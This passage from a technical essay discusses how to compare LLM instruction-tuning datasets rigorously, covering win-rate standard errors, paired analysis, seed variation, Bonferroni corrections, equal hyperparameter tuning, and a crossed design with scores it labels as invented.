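On Qwen3-4B, scores after SFT did not even roughly predict scores after RL. SFT on more examples raised the SFT score substantially, but all the models scored about the same after RL. More passes over the same SFT data made the final score worse.

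Kang and colleagues didn't study DPO, the more common next step for chat models. The few DPO results in the dataset papers show that it can change the gaps between datasets. After SFT, filtered Magpie-Pro led filtered Magpie-Air by 2.4 points on LC and 4.0 on Arena-Hard. After DPO, its lead on LC grew to 4.6 points, but the two scored 35.7% and 35.9% on Arena-Hard. Each model was trained on its own preference data, so DPO on the same pairs might have given a different result.

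In Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues' comparison, DPO did not change the order of three datasets on Arena-Hard. It reduced UltraChat's lead over the Tulu mixture from 4.9 points to 1.4, but Magpie's lead over both grew. If DPO generally helps more after SFT on weaker answers, as Sharma and colleagues found, preference training will shrink differences caused by a weak response generator, and a dataset with older answers may be a better starting point than its SFT score suggests.

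## Designing a comparison that isolates the data

Besides holding everything but the data constant, an experimenter needs to repeat the comparison enough times to tell a real gap from chance. Larger random errors require more repetitions.

### Three sources of random error

A fine-tuned model's score would be slightly different on another set of equally suitable requests. It would also change if the judge scored the same answers again, or if the experimenter retrained the model. Retraining usually uses a new random seed, the number that fixes the order of the examples and other chance details. If the training set is a sample from a larger dataset, drawing another sample changes the score too.

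The error from the choice of requests is the easiest to calculate. If a model wins a share p of N comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

The standard error of a 15% win rate on 500 requests is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 500), or about 1.6 points. If two such models answered separate sets of requests, the gap between them would have a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.3 points. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the gap would have to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 4.4 points.

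In the Magpie paper, the unfiltered Magpie-Air scores 15.8% on Arena-Hard and the filtered version scores 14.9%. The 0.9-point gap is less than half a standard error, so it doesn't show whether the filter hurt. The formula is only approximate for Arena-Hard, where the judge gives weighted verdicts in both orders. The published interval for Llama-3-8B-Instruct implies a standard error of about one point, but even then two models would have to differ by about 2.8 points for the gap to be distinguishable from noise.

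That interval may also be too narrow. Li and colleagues resampled 1,000 verdicts, but the two verdicts on one request are hardly independent. The requests are also related, because Arena-Hard has two from each of 250 topics. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction for questions that come in groups. If results for the two requests on a topic had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would rise from 1.6 to about 1.75 points.

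Xu and colleagues give no errors for Arena-Hard. For AlpacaEval, they list a value labelled "SD" beside each plain win rate, and these values roughly follow the formula above. For WildChat, which has a win rate of 10.58% on 805 requests, the formula gives 1.08 points and they list 0.92. For filtered Magpie-Pro, it gives 1.61 and they list 1.35. The listed values are probably lower because AlpacaEval's judge returns a probability instead of a whole win or loss.

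The "SD" is therefore a standard error based on how one model's results vary from request to request. It includes some of the judge's inconsistency, because every verdict has its own random error, but it doesn't measure how much scores would vary between training runs. One run might happen to produce a model that writes fuller answers and wins slightly more often on every kind of request. Its results would still vary about as much from request to request, so the "SD" wouldn't show that the run was lucky.

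### Comparing models on the same requests

The fine-tuned models in a dataset comparison all answer the same requests, which makes the gap between them more certain than the calculation above suggests. Some requests are hard for every model, and these don't affect the gap. For two models A and B, the variance (the square of the standard error, before dividing by N) is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

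The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the models tend to win on the same requests. Suppose A wins on 79 of 500 requests and B on 75, and both win on 45. A alone then wins on 34 and B alone on 30. Only these 64 requests affect the difference, so its standard error is about √64, or 8 requests. That is 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 if the covariance were zero. A's lead of four requests is half a standard error, and A would need a lead of about 16 requests, or 3.1 points, to pass the 5% test.

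If each model answers every request several times, averaging the answers can make much smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. At an accuracy of about 50%, two models must differ by 11 points to be distinguished if the analysis ignores pairing, by 8 points if it uses pairing, and by 2 to 4 points if it also averages over many answers.

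Wang also found that, across many tests, the paired error of a gap is about as large as the ordinary error of one model's score. The example with 64 requests fits this rule of thumb. However, all the data came from tests with correct answers, so the rule may not hold for judged win rates. Experimenters can check by calculating the paired error directly, but readers can do so only if the experimenters publish the verdict on every request.

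AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate (LC) comes from a regression, so subtracting one verdict from another isn't enough to compare two models. To see how much the gap between their LC scores varies, an experimenter can resample the 805 requests many times and refit both regressions on the same resampled requests each time.

### How much repeated training runs differ

The best published figures for this kind of comparison come from the twenty-generator study. Xu and colleagues trained one base model on each of four random samples of 80,000 pairs from a set of 100,000.

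| Sample | LC | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.26 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 13.40 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 14.77 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 13.57 | 11.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.88 |

They conclude that their evaluation is robust because the average of LC, the plain AlpacaEval win rate and the Arena-Hard score varied by only 2.9% of its value. But the average looks stable partly because the sample with the highest LC had the lowest Arena-Hard score, and the sample with the lowest LC had the highest. On Arena-Hard alone, the variation was 7.4%. Any two samples also shared about 80% of their pairs, so separate samples from a larger pool might differ more. With only four runs, the true standard deviation on Arena-Hard could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.3 points.

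The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, or about 1.2 points on Arena-Hard. This is more than the 0.9-point gap between the two versions of Magpie-Air. Combining it with the paired error of 1.6 points gives about 2.0, though this counts some variation twice, because both figures include chance differences in individual answers.

In the WebR comparison, Jiang and colleagues published only the average of their five runs on each dataset. If their runs varied as much as those in the table, the averages have run-to-run errors of about 0.3 points on LC and 0.4 on Arena-Hard. WebR-Pro's LC is 34.36% in their main results and 34.17% in a later table, which is about the difference one would expect between separate sets of five runs. Their unpublished scores for individual runs are probably the best evidence on run-to-run variation, which they could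 have reported in one extra column.

Other fine-tuning experiments show that variation between seeds depends heavily on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the variance in accuracy over five seeds on standard language tests. The corresponding standard deviations range from about 0.3 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same, to 4.3 on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering test, the gaps were statistically significant more often than expected if the choice of questions were the only source of error, and on another they were significant less often. An experimenter therefore has to measure the variation for the benchmark and datasets being compared.

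Choosing the best of several runs raises a score even if the data is no better. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) fine-tuned BERT many times with different seeds, and on some tasks the best run matched newer models that had better pretraining. With a standard deviation of 0.88 points between runs, the best of five would on average score about one point above the mean. A team that compares its own best run with a single run for each rival gains that point from selection alone.

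Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, give a formula for the smallest true gap that an experiment with k runs per dataset would detect 80% of the time:

δ = 2.80 · σ · √(2/k)

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs. With the values for LC and Arena-Hard from the twenty-generator study, the formula gives these gaps in points:

| Runs per dataset | LC | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
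| 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

These figures leave out the error from the choice of requests, which more training runs don't remove. They are also optimistic if the experimenter picks the largest gap after seeing the results. In 761 fine-tuning runs on mathematics, Chen, Chen and colleagues tested six pairs of skills to see whether it matters which skill a model learns first. The largest gap was 6.2 points, more than the 5.4 that three seeds should have been able to detect, but two repeats gave 1.0 and −1.5 points. The researchers estimate that their design could detect a gap of 3.1 points for a pair chosen in advance, but that a pair chosen for having the largest gap would need a gap of at least 14.4 points.

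### Correcting for many datasets

The same problem arises when a table compares many datasets. If ten datasets were equally good and each had one training run, run-to-run variation alone would put the best about 2.7 points above the worst on Arena-Hard. Ten datasets also form 45 pairs, and about two of those would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For all 45 pairs, a gap must then exceed 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96. For a team comparing only its own dataset with nine others, the threshold is 2.77. With a paired standard error of 1.6 points, these thresholds are 5.2 and 4.4 points. Unfiltered Magpie-Pro's lead of 7.2 points over WildChat on Arena-Hard exceeds both, but WildChat's lead of 0.5 points over OpenHermes 2.5 is too small for either.

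Holm's method is a slightly less strict alternative. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the most significant gap, relaxes the threshold for each gap after that, and stops at the first gap that fails. A team that names its main comparison before training needs no correction for that comparison.

### One recipe or equal tuning

Most dataset papers use the same learning rate and number of passes for every dataset. This is a fair test for a developer who wants to know which dataset works best with a fixed training recipe. It is less fair as a test of the data, because the same settings can suit one dataset and not another. A small dataset may need more passes, and a dataset with long responses puts more text into each update.

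*OpenDataArena* shows why identical settings aren't always sensible. Its standard recipe cuts every example off at 4,096 tokens, which would remove most of a 14,000-token answer. For datasets of long reasoning, the team raises the limit to 32,768 tokens, turns on packing, and changes the batch size and learning rate. On Llama, the learning rate rises from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, a far smaller change than on Qwen2.5. The warm-up period, when the learning rate is still rising, can also favour large datasets if its length is fixed. Xu and colleagues used 100 updates for every dataset, whereas Jiang and colleagues used a tenth of each run, so warm-up took the same share of training for small and large datasets.

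The alternative is to tune the settings for every dataset with equal effort. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) argues that a training method with adjustable settings isn't fully defined until someone says how to choose them, so an experiment that compares methods also compares their tuning procedures and the ranges of values searched. The same applies to a dataset whose score depends on the learning rate.

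Hyperparameter choices can change how datasets rank. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) trained GPT2-Small on different versions of a web dataset. Slightly increasing the learning rate reversed their ranking, even though both learning rates were close to the best one. Of the settings tested, the learning rate affected the ranking most. The experiments covered pretraining and measured loss on ordinary text, so they show that such reversals happen but not how often they happen with instruction datasets.

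Unequal tuning distorts a comparison the most. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) ranked 40 models on small classification tasks. When one model was tuned on the test itself and its rivals on separate validation data, 18 of the 40 changed rank. When every model was tuned on the test, only two did, because all the scores rose by similar amounts. A dataset team that searches for good settings for its own data but copies old settings for its rivals is closer to the first case.

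For this reason, choosing training settings by their benchmark scores may be fairly harmless. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried eight learning rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, and chose the one with the best AlpacaEval score. The chosen scores will be a little too high, but a comparison between models that all had the same search can still be sound. Choosing the settings on a few hundred separate requests is better. These should come from outside the datasets being compared, because requests that resemble one dataset would favour settings that suit it. Publishing the score for every setting also lets readers see whether the winner depends on the tuning.

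### Templates, masking and decoding

The chat template is the arrangement of markers that separates the user's message from the model's answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared different templates on an early version of its training data. The model's average score was 52.6 with the Tulu 2 template and 51.6 with the Llama 3 template. This one-point difference is as large as many gaps between datasets, so all models that share a base model should be trained and tested with the same template.

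Loss masking, which leaves the instructions out of the loss, matters more when a dataset's instructions are long relative to its responses. In WebR-Basic, the instructions average 441 tokens and the responses 381, because most instructions contain part of a web page. Without masking, more than half of the tokens in the loss would come from web pages and requests. Masking the instructions in every dataset is the simplest choice when the aim is to compare how well models answer.

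Xu and colleagues used a repetition penalty on AlpacaEval but not on Arena-Hard or WildBench. The penalty probably has more effect on a model that writes long answers with many headings and lists than on a model that writes two sentences, because long answers reuse more tokens. An experimenter should therefore fix one setting in advance and check that the ranking stays the same without the penalty.

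Greedy decoding makes a model's answers repeatable, but it doesn't necessarily make a comparison more precise. On a test of code understanding, Wang found that lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced variation between repeated answers but increased variation between questions, leaving the total error about the same.

### The closest published design

An experimenter can separate the effect of the instructions from that of the response generator by having two generators each answer the same two sets of instructions. Jiang and colleagues came close to this design with Magpie and WebR. Each table cell gives the length-controlled (LC) AlpacaEval win rate, then the Arena-Hard score.

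| Dataset | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 23.6 / 14.0 | 32.6 / 28.0 |
| WebR | 25.3 / 16.5 | 34.4 / 31.1 |

Switching the dataset from Magpie to WebR adds 1.7 points to AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate and 2.8 points to the Arena-Hard score, averaged over the two generators. Switching the generator from Llama to GPT-4o mini adds 9.0 and 14.3 points, averaged over the two datasets. The generator's effect is about five times as large as the dataset's on both benchmarks.

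The design has some confounds. Each generator also wrote WebR's instructions, so the instructions in that row differ between generators. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is related to one of the generators, and the datasets had equal numbers of examples but different amounts of text.

The effect of instructions may also depend on the base model. Jiang and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 base models on WebR-Pro and on instructions from older datasets, using GPT-4o mini to write the responses for both. WebR-Pro's lead on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate was close to zero with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, 2.3 points with 7 billion and 4.1 with 14 billion. On Arena-Hard, WebR-Pro was 1.1 points behind on the smallest model and 3.1 ahead on the largest. An experiment on the smallest model alone would have shown no benefit from the new instructions.

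### A crossed design with invented scores

A fuller version would use two instruction sets and two response generators, with each generator answering both sets. The experimenter would train two base models from different families three times on each of the four combinations. Two judges from different companies would score every model. To limit preference leakage, neither judge should be related to either generator. For example, if Gemma and Mistral models write the responses, OpenAI and Anthropic could supply the judges.

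Each combination has the same number of response tokens, say 40 million. If G's answers average 400 tokens and H's average 500, G needs 100,000 instructions and H needs 80,000. For each run, the experimenter shuffles an instruction set, then takes instructions from the top of the list until the answers reach the limit. H's instructions are then a subset of G's. Because every run uses a new shuffle, the variation between runs includes the effect of drawing a different sample.

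The scores below are invented. They are Arena-Hard win rates for the first base model, averaged over three runs and two judges.

| Instructions | Generator G | Generator H |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 14.0 | 20.0 |
| Set B | 16.0 | 25.0 |

Writing Y for the score in each cell, the average effect of using B's instructions instead of A's is

I = ½ · [ (Y_BG − Y_AG) + (Y_BH − Y_AH) ] = ½ · (2.0 + 5.0) = 3.5

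The average effect of using H instead of G is

R = ½ · [ (Y_AH − Y_AG) + (Y_BH − Y_BG) ] = ½ · (6.0 + 9.0) = 7.5

The interaction is the extra benefit of B's instructions when H answers them:

X = (Y_BH − Y_AH) − (Y_BG − Y_AG) = 5.0 − 2.0 = 3.0

PiKa's results suggest that such interactions exist, since its difficult instructions seemed to help when GPT-4o answered them but not when Llama did.

Suppose one team had released set A with G's answers and another had released set B with H's answers. A comparison of the released datasets would show a gap of 11 points, and the second team might credit its instructions with the whole gap. In the crossed design, the instructions account for 3.5 points on average and the generator for 7.5.

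The interaction X has a larger margin of error than the average effects I and R. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and each cell has r runs, the run-to-run error is σ/√r for I and R but 2σ/√r for X. With an invented σ of 0.9 and three runs, that is 0.5 points for I and R and 1.0 for X. Suppose also that the choice of requests adds an error of 1.0 point to each gap between instruction sets, independently for the two generators. The total error is then about 0.9 points for I and 1.7 for X. The instruction effect of 3.5 points is four times its error, so it is fairly secure, but the interaction of 3.0 points is less than twice its error and could be chance. Halving the interaction's error would take four times as many runs and requests.

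The experimenter should also calculate the effects separately for each base model and judge. These figures are invented too, and the first two rows average to the effects above.

| Base model | Judge | Instructions | Generator | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 3.7 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| First | Second | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Second | First | 0.6 | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| Second | Second | 0.4 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

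With these results, B's instructions would help the first base model and do little for the second under both judges. An overall average of 2.0 points would not describe the effect on either model. Generator H would be better in all four rows, but the size of its advantage would depend heavily on the judge, so the experimenter should report a range instead of one number.

### Number of runs and cost

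Two instruction sets, two generators and two base models, with three runs of each combination, make 24 training runs. Trying three learning rates for each of the eight combinations adds another 24. These tuning runs shouldn't count among the three repeats, because the experimenter would be keeping the ones that happened to do well.

Jiang and colleagues needed about nine hours on four GPUs to train Llama-3-8B on 100,000 pairs for four passes. At that rate, all 48 runs would take 18 days on one such machine. Other costs are small by comparison. Generating all of WebR-Pro with GPT-4o mini, including the instructions, cost an estimated $38.57. At 2024 prices, having two judges score 24 models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard would cost about $1,440.

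If the budget is small, the second base model should be dropped first. This halves the number of runs to 24 but limits the conclusions to one base model. The learning rate can then be tuned once for each generator, on an equal mixture of the two instruction sets so that neither has an advantage. That leaves 12 main runs and 6 tuning runs. Dropping the third repeat brings the total to 14 runs, which take a little over five days on the same machine.

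A much smaller base model would save more, but the Qwen2.5 results suggest it could hide the effect of the instructions. The second judge costs too little to be worth dropping. A single run per combination would save another four runs, but the experimenter couldn't measure how much the scores vary between runs.
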